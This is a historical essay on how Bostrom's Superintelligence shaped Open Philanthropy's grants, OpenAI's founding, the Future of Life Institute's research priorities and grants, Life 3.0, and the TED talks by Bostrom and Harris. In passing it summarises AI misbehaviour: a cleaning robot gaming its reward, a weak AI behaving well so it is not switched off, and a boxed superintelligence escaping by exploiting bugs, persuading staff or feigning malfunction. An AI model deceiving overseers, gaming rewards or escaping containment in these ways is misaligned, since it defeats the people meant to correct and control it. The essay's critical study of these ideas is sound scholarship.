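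A book can change someone's mind without containing a new argument if experts publish no strong objection to it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Karnofsky had been 80 per cent sure that experts had a strong objection. If they had one, there was a one in four chance that none of them would publish it even after a famous book. The chance that a strong objection existed but stayed unpublished is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, the same as the chance that there was none. Having seen no strong objection, he should be only 50 per cent sure that one exists.

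The result depends on how readily experts reply to trade books. If they would have kept quiet nine times out of ten, Karnofsky's confidence should fall only to 78 per cent. He also had to judge for himself whether the published criticisms were strong, although he had looked to experts because he felt unable to judge. Russell's support was not simply an effect of the book, since he had already spoken at FHI's conference in 2013.

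Karnofsky names several other causes. Another major influence was a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Reports from it convinced him that experts were not holding back a decisive objection. Progress in machine learning also weakened his own earlier objection. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for acting, so it may produce an effective agent more easily than an effective tool. Deep learning also makes it hard to see how a system reaches its answers, and Karnofsky's tool was supposed to show its reasoning. He had also come to think better of MIRI's management and of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. Many of its members took AI risk seriously.

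In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described going from sceptic to advocate, and called this change "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. The organisation did not adopt all of Bostrom's priorities. In its 2015 review of the subject, it recommended *Superintelligence* without endorsing all the book's arguments. It left open whether useful tools would come before dangerous agents, and judged that the use of AI for war or social control might matter as much as losing control of it. It also noted that neither MIRI nor FHI had made such misuse a major focus.

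### What the money paid for

The book's success gave Karnofsky a new worry, that it had persuaded other donors too and the subject might no longer need his organisation's money. Musk had already given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, for research grants. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications and decided there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover.

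| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.186 million | More projects in its grants programme |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million over three years | General support, with a seat on the board |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years | General support |

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains which research Open Philanthropy found most promising, though with low confidence. It wanted AI systems whose reasoning people could check, that could cope with unfamiliar situations or recognise when to stop, and that could tell how sure they were of an answer. It also wanted better forecasts of AI's effects on society. Ordinary trained systems already fell short in the three technical areas, so researchers could work on them without accepting any of Bostrom's claims about superintelligence. Open Philanthropy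 was more tentative about value learning, but thought early attempts might be useful later if more advanced systems needed to represent human values. It also noted that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winning projects, perhaps because the small budgets had put off some leading research groups.

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership instead, although most of OpenAI's work at the time went into making AI more capable. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee work on safety and governance. In its explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) argued that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei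 and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The size of the grant drew criticism. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted it as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and argued that the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI, which mainly gained the approval of a funder known for its concern about safety. This argument looked plausible while OpenAI was advertising $1 billion in pledges. But according to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. On those figures, the $30 million grant was more than a fifth of all its donations.

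MIRI's grant came five years after Karnofsky had declined to recommend the institute. Open Philanthropy also supported FHI and Stuart Russell's new centre at Berkeley. By 2020 it had committed $114.8 million to work on the risks of advanced AI, which the University of Oxford attributes partly to *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky himself named the book, which is good evidence that it contributed. But an Open Philanthropy programme officer told the university that Bostrom's work on "astronomical waste", about how much future value humanity could lose, had been important early on. People had pointed Karnofsky to that argument soon after he started GiveWell, so some of Bostrom's influence on the funder predates the book.

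### Altman's essays and Google's lead

Bostrom clearly influenced Altman. In early 2015, when Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he published two essays on the dangers of AI. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence and described *Superintelligence* as "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

Altman's argument is a shorter version of Bostrom's. A machine need not be malicious to wipe people out, because most goals "could make use of resources currently being used by humans". Altman leaves out Bostrom's conditions that the machine has no serious rivals and can expand easily. He also draws on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted.

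The second essay reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* proposes government regulation. Altman wanted regulators to monitor companies developing superhuman systems. Past a certain point, companies would have to work on computers cut off from the internet and let outsiders review parts of the code. The first superhuman system would also have to follow a rule against harming humanity, directly or indirectly. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such a rule into a machine. He was therefore assuming a solution to the control problem, though he called for research on it to begin at once.

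Altman's essays also show other influences. He wrote that neural networks and reinforcement learning had done better than he expected at describing photographs and playing video games. He thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for reading drafts. Altman encountered the book, the technical results and the people who worried about AI at about the same time, so their effects on him are hard to separate.

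Within months, Altman's focus had moved from regulation to starting a laboratory. Much of the founders' correspondence became public through the lawsuit Musk later brought against Altman and OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI and that, if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and proposed holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way.

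Altman had read Bostrom's book before he proposed either plan, so the book alone cannot explain why he switched. The emails suggest that the reason was Google, which owned DeepMind. Musk had recommended the book in 2014, but he too gives a different reason for founding OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he testified at the trial in April 2026 that his concerns took shape at a 2015 meeting with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who accused him of favouring humans over digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the court. Musk had an interest in presenting himself as the founder who cared about humanity, and the verdict did not settle whether his account was true, because the jury found that he had sued too late (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

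Neither the founding emails of 2015 nor the public statement of 11 December mentions Bostrom. The statement (OpenAI, 2015) describes the recent successes of deep learning and warns that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". The founders wrote it to recruit machine learning researchers, many of whom might have found talk of superintelligence off-putting, so the omission is weak evidence that the book did not matter to them. Together, the documents suggest that the book helped persuade Altman, and probably Musk, that the stakes were very high. Distrust of Google better explains why they responded by building a competitor.

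### Whether a warning started a race

OpenAI's founding gave critics a reason to think *Superintelligence* had backfired. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) says people in AI safety had long avoided publicity because they feared starting a race to build superintelligence. The article concludes that this fear was justified, because the book became a bestseller and "partially motivated OpenAI's founding". Bostrom meant the prospect of a single dominant project as a reason to solve the control problem first, but a reader who distrusts the leading project can also take it as a reason to build superintelligence sooner.

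The founders' emails support part of this charge. On launch day, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. In February 2016 Musk urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took, since otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". OpenAI clearly made the competition for researchers fiercer, but it did not start it. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, before the book came out, and according to the same emails, Facebook had offered one of the founders about $1.25 million a year.

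Altman's main answer was that somebody would build the technology anyway. He and Musk also argued that AI would be safer if many people had it, because many systems of similar strength could keep any one bad actor in check. The launch statement made safety a condition, saying that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) and AFP's *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015) both quote this original wording. The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", without "safely".

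Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked this reasoning in *Should AI Be Open*, an essay that the Future of Life Institute republished. Altman had worried about a "Dr. Evil" getting hold of a single AI far more powerful than any other. Alexander replied that if Dr. Evil managed to use a superintelligence, people should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because somebody would at least be controlling it. This was Bostrom's point about the control problem. Spreading a technology helps if the danger comes from bad owners, but not if no owner can control it.

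The plan also depended on how fast AI would improve. If progress is gradual, many laboratories can stay close together and their systems may restrain one another. In a fast takeoff, the laboratories cannot stay close enough for this to work, and publishing research only increases the number of groups that might reach superintelligence first. Musk feared that DeepMind would end up with "one mind to rule the world", which requires a large and lasting lead, but his remedy required leads to stay small. The fear and the remedy are consistent only if DeepMind's lead came from hiring the best people and keeping its methods secret, because a rival that published its work could then reduce that lead.

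In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely accepted the argument. He agreed that if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as the technology came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said "open" meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that publishing the science was useful for now because it attracted recruits. Musk replied "Yup". In March, Greg Brockman, another founder, prepared a similar answer for a magazine's fact-checker, saying that OpenAI might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology. When Open Philanthropy made its grant a year later, it said it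 had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly but no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

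## The Future of Life Institute: the 2015 letter and grants, and Life 3.0

The Future of Life Institute, a new charity with almost no paid staff, organised the conference that helped change Karnofsky's mind. It took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Within six months the meeting had led to an open letter, a list of research priorities and 37 grants. Tegmark's popular book *Life 3.0* came out in August 2017, so in this case the research agenda came before the book.

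### The conference in Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 79 participants and credits the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's co-founders, with paying for the event. The organisers admitted no journalists and let nobody repeat a speaker's remarks without permission, so the public record consists mainly of the programme and some slides. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the meeting opened with a morning of overview talks and then gave three hours to each of four subjects:

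- Economics, with Andrew McAfee, James Manyika of McKinsey and Michael Osborne of Oxford.
- How and when people might create human-level AI, with Demis Hassabis, Dileep George and Tom Mitchell.
- "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Nick Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk.
- Law and ethics, with Joshua Greene, Heather Roff and David Vladeck.

Popular books had helped make some of these speakers prominent. The participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) mention *Superintelligence* for Bostrom and *The Second Machine Age* for both McAfee and his co-author Erik Brynjolfsson, who gave one of the overview talks. The guests also included the future OpenAI founders Musk and Ilya Sutskever and the future TED speaker Sam Harris. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then doctoral students, also attended and co-wrote *Concrete Problems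 in AI Safety* the following year.

The conference was only partly a response to *Superintelligence*, which had come out six months earlier. Two members of the organising committee, Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, had led a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008 and 2009 for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. The committee also included Stuart Russell, Brynjolfsson and the three founders of DeepMind. Bostrom was not a member, but the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) says it helped organise the conference and write the technical agenda. In April 2014, three months before the book came out, Tegmark and Russell had joined the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek in an article complaining that hardly anyone did serious research on the risks of superintelligent machines.

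### What the open letter said

The open letter that came out of the meeting, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), makes modest claims: AI is progressing steadily and will probably affect society more and more, research on making it robust and beneficial is therefore important and timely, and there are specific things to work on now. The letter suggests that AI might help to end disease and poverty. It refers to "potential pitfalls" but does not name any. It does not mention superintelligence or human extinction, or call for a slowdown.

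The letter was mild enough for people with very different views to sign. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky signed it, but so did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. More than 8,000 people had signed within about a year. Karnofsky noted that the letter did not clearly endorse *Superintelligence*. The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers now regarded safety as a respectable subject, but weak evidence of how many accepted Bostrom's argument.

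The 2015 letter called only for research, which few people in the field had reason to oppose. The institute later gave up this approach. In a 2025 statement, it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs*, reported on the statement's famous backers.

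### The short-term research priorities

The letter's substance is in an attached document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), which *AI Magazine* also published in late 2015. An early version is dated 23 January 2015, less than three weeks after the conference. Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute and had proposed the value learning rule that *Superintelligence* discusses.

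The document divides its examples into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term list begins with economic questions: which jobs machines will take over and when, which markets AI might disrupt, which policies would help people who lose work, and whether measures such as gross domestic product still capture how well an automated economy is doing.

The next group covers law and ethics. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits", so the document asks which legal rules would let society benefit from the cars. It also asks how a car should weigh a small risk of injury against near-certain property damage, whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, how to protect privacy, and what professional duties computer scientists have. The list has no item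 on algorithms that score people unfairly.

The third group is technical and has four headings:

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys its specification | Checking systems that rewrite themselves |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Choosing requirements that do not reward bad behaviour | Giving a very capable system human values |
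| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Detecting intrusions and malicious software | Containing a system that may itself be hostile |
| Control | If I built it wrong, can I fix it? | Handing a car back to its driver | Building systems that do not resist being shut down |

The most useful idea in the document is the difference between verification and validity. A proof about a system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even if the proof is correct, the system may still do harm because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong set of requirements.

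The example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner has to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. If, to use made-up numbers, the room holds 10 units of dirt and the robot earns one point per unit collected, cleaning the room once earns 10 points. If the robot then empties the container onto the floor and cleans up again five times, it earns 60 points in total, and the floor is no cleaner. Verification would not catch this, because the robot meets its formal requirement. This kind of failure, called reward hacking, can happen in a household appliance, so the example doesn't depend on superintelligence or on forecasts about the future. If the designers instead reward a clean floor at the end of the day, the robot gains nothing by emptying its container.

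### The long-term priorities

The long-term list concerns systems that would outperform people at most mental tasks. Russell and colleagues argue that the chance of such systems being built is not negligible, and that this justifies a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies insuring a house. They do not argue that such systems are coming soon. They mention that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The insurance argument was easier for sceptics to accept because it avoids the dispute over the speed of takeoff. But a homeowner knows what an insurance policy will pay, whereas nobody knew whether research in 2015 would reduce a danger from machines that did not exist. The argument supports some spending but does not show how much to spend or what to spend it on.

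The main difficulty in verification is self-improvement. Suppose an AI will adopt a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version also relies on proofs, so the AI must show that those proofs can be trusted. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The AI therefore cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a successor that reasons as it does can be trusted.

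In their section on validity, Russell and colleagues take up Bostrom's value loading problem, using the law as a concrete test case. Nobody can write a utility function that captures a whole body of law, and even a literal translation would fail, because legislators expect sensible people to interpret what they write. Russell and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do. They also ask how a learned concept behaves in situations very unlike its training examples.

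Long-term security includes designing "containers" for systems that may be unsafe. Control includes the off-switch problem and systems' tendency to acquire resources. The last item is the intelligence explosion. Russell and colleagues quote the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" about the prospect and its recommendation to study it anyway.

*The Second Machine Age* appears only in the economic part, cited for the claim that AI will probably make humanity richer overall and for policies to help people without work. *Superintelligence* appears in six places, all in the long-term half, on systems that manipulate their own rewards, indirect ways of specifying goals, containment, the difficulty of keeping control, goals of limited scope, and the intelligence explosion. The acknowledgements thank Brynjolfsson for comments but do not name Bostrom.

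The long-term half also cites six technical reports that MIRI issued in 2014 and the paper by MIRI and FHI that introduced corrigibility. The most specific problems, such as how an AI system could trust its successor or accept being shut down, came from those specialists. The book was more often cited for the general worry. Most of the short-term technical list would have made sense to an engineer who had read no popular books on AI.

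### Where the first grants went

Musk announced a gift of $10 million on 15 January 2015. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He credited the letter, but he had recommended *Superintelligence* five months earlier and had spoken at the session on the intelligence explosion, so he was already leaning towards this view before he saw the signatures.

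The institute received almost 300 proposals for a total of $105 million. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 teams would receive about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The annual report gives a total of $7.1 million, although the individual sums it lists add up to $6.70 million. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

The table below uses those sums, and the descriptions in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It counts each grant once, under the main research problem proposed in its public summary.

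| Problem | Grants | Total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting and strategy for advanced AI | 5 | $1.79 million | 27% |
| Making AI systems reliable, secure and explainable | 9 | $1.56 million | 23% |
| Giving machines human preferences or ethics | 8 | $1.41 million | 21% |
| Keeping advanced or self-modifying agents under control | 5 | $0.63 million | 9% |
| Law, weapons and responsible research | 4 | $0.56 million | 8% |
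| Jobs, markets and economies of many AIs | 4 | $0.55 million | 8% |
| Training people | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% |

Some classifications are debatable. Daniel Weld's $200,000 project on stopping planning software from causing harmful side effects counts here as ethics but could equally count as reliability. Moving it would change each category's share by three percentage points.

Most of the money in the first row is a single grant of $1.5 million to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. It was more than a fifth of all the money awarded and over four times the next largest grant. Without it, forecasting and strategy would have received under $300,000. Bostrom's influence on the programme is clearest here, though the grant funded policy research rather than work on the technical problems in his book.

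The grants for reliability went mostly to established computer scientists, for problems that the popular books had hardly discussed. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the AAAI, received $200,000 to study "unknown unknowns", situations that a system's designers never anticipated. His proposed system would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, rather than always taking the one with the highest expected utility, and would ask people for help when it was unsure. Percy Liang of Stanford wanted systems that detect when their assumptions have failed, since a self-driving car that performs well in most conditions may behave arbitrarily badly in a natural disaster.

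Value learning had been highly speculative a few years earlier, but it did better in the grants than one might expect. Russell received $342,727, the largest grant for any research project, partly to study how a machine should allow for human limits when it infers what people value. For example, it should not conclude that people don't mind cancer because they have not cured it. Owain Evans, at Oxford, received $227,212 to work on a similar problem. Software that assumes people always choose what is best for them will infer that a student who leaves every essay until the last night enjoys working at night. Evans wanted algorithms that allow for procrastination and impulse.

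The programme also funded both sides of a disagreement about self-improving machines. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to build toy agents that use partial solutions to the Gödel problem. Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, received $196,650. He rejected proofs as too dependent on unrealistic assumptions, and his team would instead let a machine change itself in small, reversible steps and test each change against experience.

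Research on jobs received little funding by comparison. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's subject had taken up a quarter of the main conference sessions and came first on the priorities list, but only two grants addressed it, one for a study of tax policy in an automated economy and one for a one-day meeting in Washington. Together they came to $145,318, about 2 per cent of the total. Economists took up the subject separately, in a letter that the Future of Life Institute describes as inspired by the conference.

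Only two of the 37 summaries mention deep learning by name, one on predicting when a deep network will be wrong and one on teaching such networks moral concepts. Those two projects also received about 2 per cent of the money. Even if progress in deep learning was already driving the safety agenda in 2015, it had little influence on this programme. The distribution of grants matches the priorities document much better than it matches any of the popular books or the latest technical results.

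### How much the grants changed

When Open Philanthropy reviewed the grant programme after a year and a half, it had become more worried about proposals that mentioned safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It thought eight of the grants, to people and groups in effective altruism, had paid for projects that might well have gone ahead regardless. It considered four projects especially likely to help the field grow, and found another nine promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme.

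The budgets also limited what the researchers could do. Musk gave the money on the condition that the institute spread it evenly over three years. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. By then the grants had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and the recipients had organised or joined 87 workshops.

The letter may have had a larger effect on government funding. Partly because of the letter, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell, who argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The call was for work on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, which was close to the reliability work in the table. The foundation could fund many researchers who would never have applied to a small charity concerned with human extinction.

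Dietterich tried to separate the programme from the publicity around it. In a statement quoted by Etopia News (2015), he welcomed the grants but criticised an article on the technology site CNET for spreading misleading ideas about the danger. Tegmark similarly complained that the new *Terminator* film distracted people from the real issues.

### The Asilomar principles

The institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. The participants drew up a list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of them supported. Five concern research, thirteen ethics and values, and five longer-term issues.

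*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes some of these letters. One says developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus on them. A third says superintelligence should be developed only to serve widely shared ethical ideals and benefit all humanity. The last two go well beyond the 2015 letter, which did not mention superintelligence, and suggest that the subject had become more respectable to discuss.

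The principles are less precise as a research agenda than the 2015 priorities document. The principle against cutting corners, for example, does not specify which safety standards a company must meet or who would check. The 2015 document included the question of whether a system could be designed not to resist shutdown, which a researcher can try to answer with a definition and a proof.

### Life 3.0 and its three problems

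The title *Life 3.0* refers to the third of three stages of life. Bacteria, in the first stage, depend on evolution for their bodies and behaviour. People, in the second, can learn new behaviour but cannot redesign their bodies. Life in the third stage could redesign both. The book opens with a story about a company that secretly builds a superintelligence. *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, in Physics Today, calls this narrative device almost a trademark of Tegmark's.

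Tegmark's main contribution to the vocabulary of alignment was to divide alignment into three problems, which the Future of Life Institute's *Friendly AI* (2017) lists as making AI learn our goals, adopt them and retain them.

To learn people's goals, a machine has to work out why they do things as well as what they do. Tegmark imagines telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arriving carsick with police helicopters in pursuit. The car did what its passenger said, but the passenger also wanted a comfortable and legal journey.

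A machine may know exactly what its passenger wants without adopting that goal as its own. Bostrom called the problem of getting it to adopt the goal "value loading", and Tegmark repeats his worry that developers may have little time to do this. With language models, getting a machine to learn people's goals has turned out to be easier than getting it to adopt them.

The third problem is getting an AI to retain its goals. Tegmark doubts that an AI that adopts good goals is guaranteed to keep them, although this should follow from Omohundro's argument that a capable agent guards its goals against change. He imagines an AI that has to maximise the number of human souls that reach heaven, and then discovers that there are no souls. The AI does not try to abandon its goal, but the goal no longer refers to anything. Tegmark also sees hints that more intelligent minds may be more inclined to change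 their goals, in a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* on Overcoming Bias ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion).

These three problems meet the tests of precision fairly well. One can be solved while the others remain unsolved, and researchers can study each one. However, Tegmark overstates how widely they had been accepted. *Friendly AI* attributes to "most researchers" the view that any superintelligence must have goals aligned with ours. The 2015 letter does not support this, because people could sign it without holding any view about superintelligence.

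### Whether the book set an agenda

Tegmark's institute had already funded work on all three problems. Russell and Evans were working on how machines could learn human goals. Benja Fallenstein's team at MIRI had $250,000, partly for models of agents that let programmers correct mistakes in the agents' goals, which is central to getting machines to adopt human goals. Kumar, Steunebrink and Seth Herd of the University of Colorado were studying whether a machine would stay safe as it changed. Fallenstein's proposal also included "ontology identification", a general form of the puzzle about souls. The problem is how a machine can take a goal defined in terms of one picture of the world and find the same goal in a better picture.

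*Life 3.0* therefore mostly reported an agenda that Tegmark had helped to write. He co-wrote the priorities document with two others and ran the institute that funded the work. Mountain Beltway's *Life 3.0, by Max Tegmark* notes that the book's epilogue tells the institute's story. Tegmark's 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, also drew on earlier material. He compared developing AI to a rocket flight, which needs steering and a destination as well as power. Tallinn had used almost the same image in the announcement of the grants three years earlier. Tegmark then recommended several of the Asilomar principles.

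*Life 3.0* did shift the emphasis toward the distant future. Jobs, weapons, law and software failures take up more than half of the priorities document but share one of the book's eight chapters. Two other chapters follow the possible future of life, one over ten thousand years and the other over billions. Reliability was the most common subject of the grants, but a reader of the book would not have guessed this.

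Tegmark also gave more weight to the question of whose goals a machine should adopt, which the grants had barely covered. In another passage that Hanson quotes, Tegmark asks whether one person or group should decide, and calls this ethical problem as crucial as alignment. Among the 37 funded projects, Francesca Rossi's work on decisions that people and machines make together came closest to this question, but it dealt with how to build values into such systems, not who was entitled to choose them.

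## The TED talks by Bostrom and Harris, and the objections of AI researchers

Two talks brought the ideas of *Superintelligence* to a much larger audience than the book had. TED, a conference organisation that puts its talks online for free, released Bostrom's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* in April 2015. The writer and podcaster Sam Harris gave *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* in June 2016.

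Harris's talk had 6.2 million views on TED's website by May 2024 and 3.7 million on YouTube by June 2026. Bostrom's had 4.6 million on TED's website, according to an undated copy of the page, and 2.7 million on YouTube by June 2026. These figures don't measure how many different people watched the talks or how many watched to the end.

Both speakers belonged to the group of people associated with the book. Harris had been a guest at the Puerto Rico conference, and the Future of Life Institute publicised his talk in Davey's *Sam Harris TED Talk* (2016). The table compares the two talks with the book's main claims.

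| Claim in the book | Bostrom's talk | Harris's talk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can say when human-level AI will arrive | Kept, though he changed the wording of the survey he cited | Kept: he argued that the date does not matter |
| Takeoff will probably be fast, depending on how hard AI is to improve | Condition dropped | Changed: he inferred the speed from that of electronic circuits |
| One project may dominate if takeoff is fast | Softened to "at least in some scenarios" | Condition dropped: a six-month lead wins the world |
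| High intelligence can go with almost any goal | Kept | Replaced by a comparison with ants |
| Most goals give reasons to seize resources, with exceptions | Exceptions dropped | Dropped |
| Value loading is hard, and there are several ways to try it | Changed: one method, and more optimism | Dropped |

### Bostrom's sixteen minutes

Bostrom's TED talk preserved the orthogonality thesis better than the other arguments from his book. He asked the audience to think of intelligence as a process that steers the future towards particular outcomes. He then said there was "no necessary connection" between being highly intelligent "in this sense" and having a goal that people would find worthwhile. As in the book, the claim relies on this narrow definition of intelligence.

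Bostrom's main example was an AI with the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it does useful or amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it takes control of the world and puts electrodes in people's facial muscles. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that jokes make each person smile for one hour a day and electrodes for 24. The weak AI tells jokes because it has no way to implant electrodes. Its goal stays the same, but the range of actions it can take grows. This is simpler than the treacherous turn in his book, in which a weak AI behaves well so that people will not switch it off. The AI in the talk isn't hiding anything, but people who judged it by its early behaviour would still not predict the electrodes.

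Bostrom called such stories "cartoon examples". He concluded that if people build a very powerful optimiser, they should make sure its objective includes everything they care about. He left out the book's exceptions, such as a goal that penalises very wide effects. He also did not explain why anyone would build a pure maximiser, although he had just told the audience that modern AI learns from data instead of following handwritten rules.

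Bostrom's talk left out most of the book's support for its forecast of a fast takeoff. He showed a line with a mouse at one end, followed by a chimpanzee, a village idiot and the physicist Edward Witten. The last two were almost together, and he argued that a machine that reached one would pass the other moments later. "The train doesn't stop at Humanville Station," he said. The picture fairly shows how little people differ from one another compared with other animals. It doesn't show how hard the next improvement would be, which the book at least discusses as "recalcitrance."

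Bostrom's figures from physics give an idea of how far machines could eventually go, but not of how long they would take to get there. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a transistor switches a billion times or more. Nerve signals travel at up to 100 metres per second, while signals in a computer can approach the speed of light. Bostrom also repeated I. J. Good's line about the last invention people need ever make, which TED used in the talk's description, but he left out Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

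Bostrom stayed closer to the book when he discussed control. He warned against counting on an off switch, because people come to depend on systems such as the internet and because chimpanzees never managed to stop humanity. A superintelligence in a sealed computer might find a software bug, talk an employee into helping, or send radio signals from its own circuits. It might also pretend to malfunction so that its programmers would look inside. He first said that nobody should be confident in such barriers, but ended with the stronger claim that the AI would get out "sooner or later".

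In his TED talk, Bostrom said he was "fairly optimistic" about value loading. He proposed that programmers build an AI that learns what people value and is motivated to act on what it has learned, so that nobody would have to write out a list of human values. This description keeps the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* between knowing values and pursuing them, but leaves out the problem of defining the right values.

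Bostrom also listed "logical uncertainty", MIRI's problem about unproved mathematical statements, among the issues to sort out. His talk thus brought an item from a specialist research agenda to a mass audience, though he gave it only half a sentence and did not explain it. He added that some parts of the control problem might have to wait until researchers know the machine's architecture.

### Harris's three assumptions

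Harris argued that superintelligence is coming, and challenged anyone who doubted it to find a mistake in one of three assumptions:

- Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
- People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
- People are not at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Harris's first assumption was that intelligence comes from information processing in physical systems. The human brain is a physical system with general intelligence, so this implies that a machine could have it too. His third assumption was that humans are not near the peak of intelligence, so machines could surpass them. Whether they do depends on his second assumption, that people will keep improving their machines. Harris said the rate of improvement didn't matter because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

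Harris's argument is wrong as it stands. Suppose people score 100 on some scale and machines score 50. If the machines gain 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second, 5 in the third and so on, they will improve every year but never get past 90. The argument needs a fourth assumption, that progress will not level off below the human level. Human brains show that physics allows human-level intelligence, but not that engineers will find a way to build it. Events since 2016 have supported Harris's conclusion better than his reasoning did.

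Harris also described only two possible futures. Either progress continues, or it stops for good, which he thought would take something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. He left out a deliberate decision to stop, which the Future of Life Institute called for in its 2025 statement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a way for states to make that decision. Harris may be right that the pressure to continue is too strong, but that is a political forecast and does not follow from the nature of information processing.

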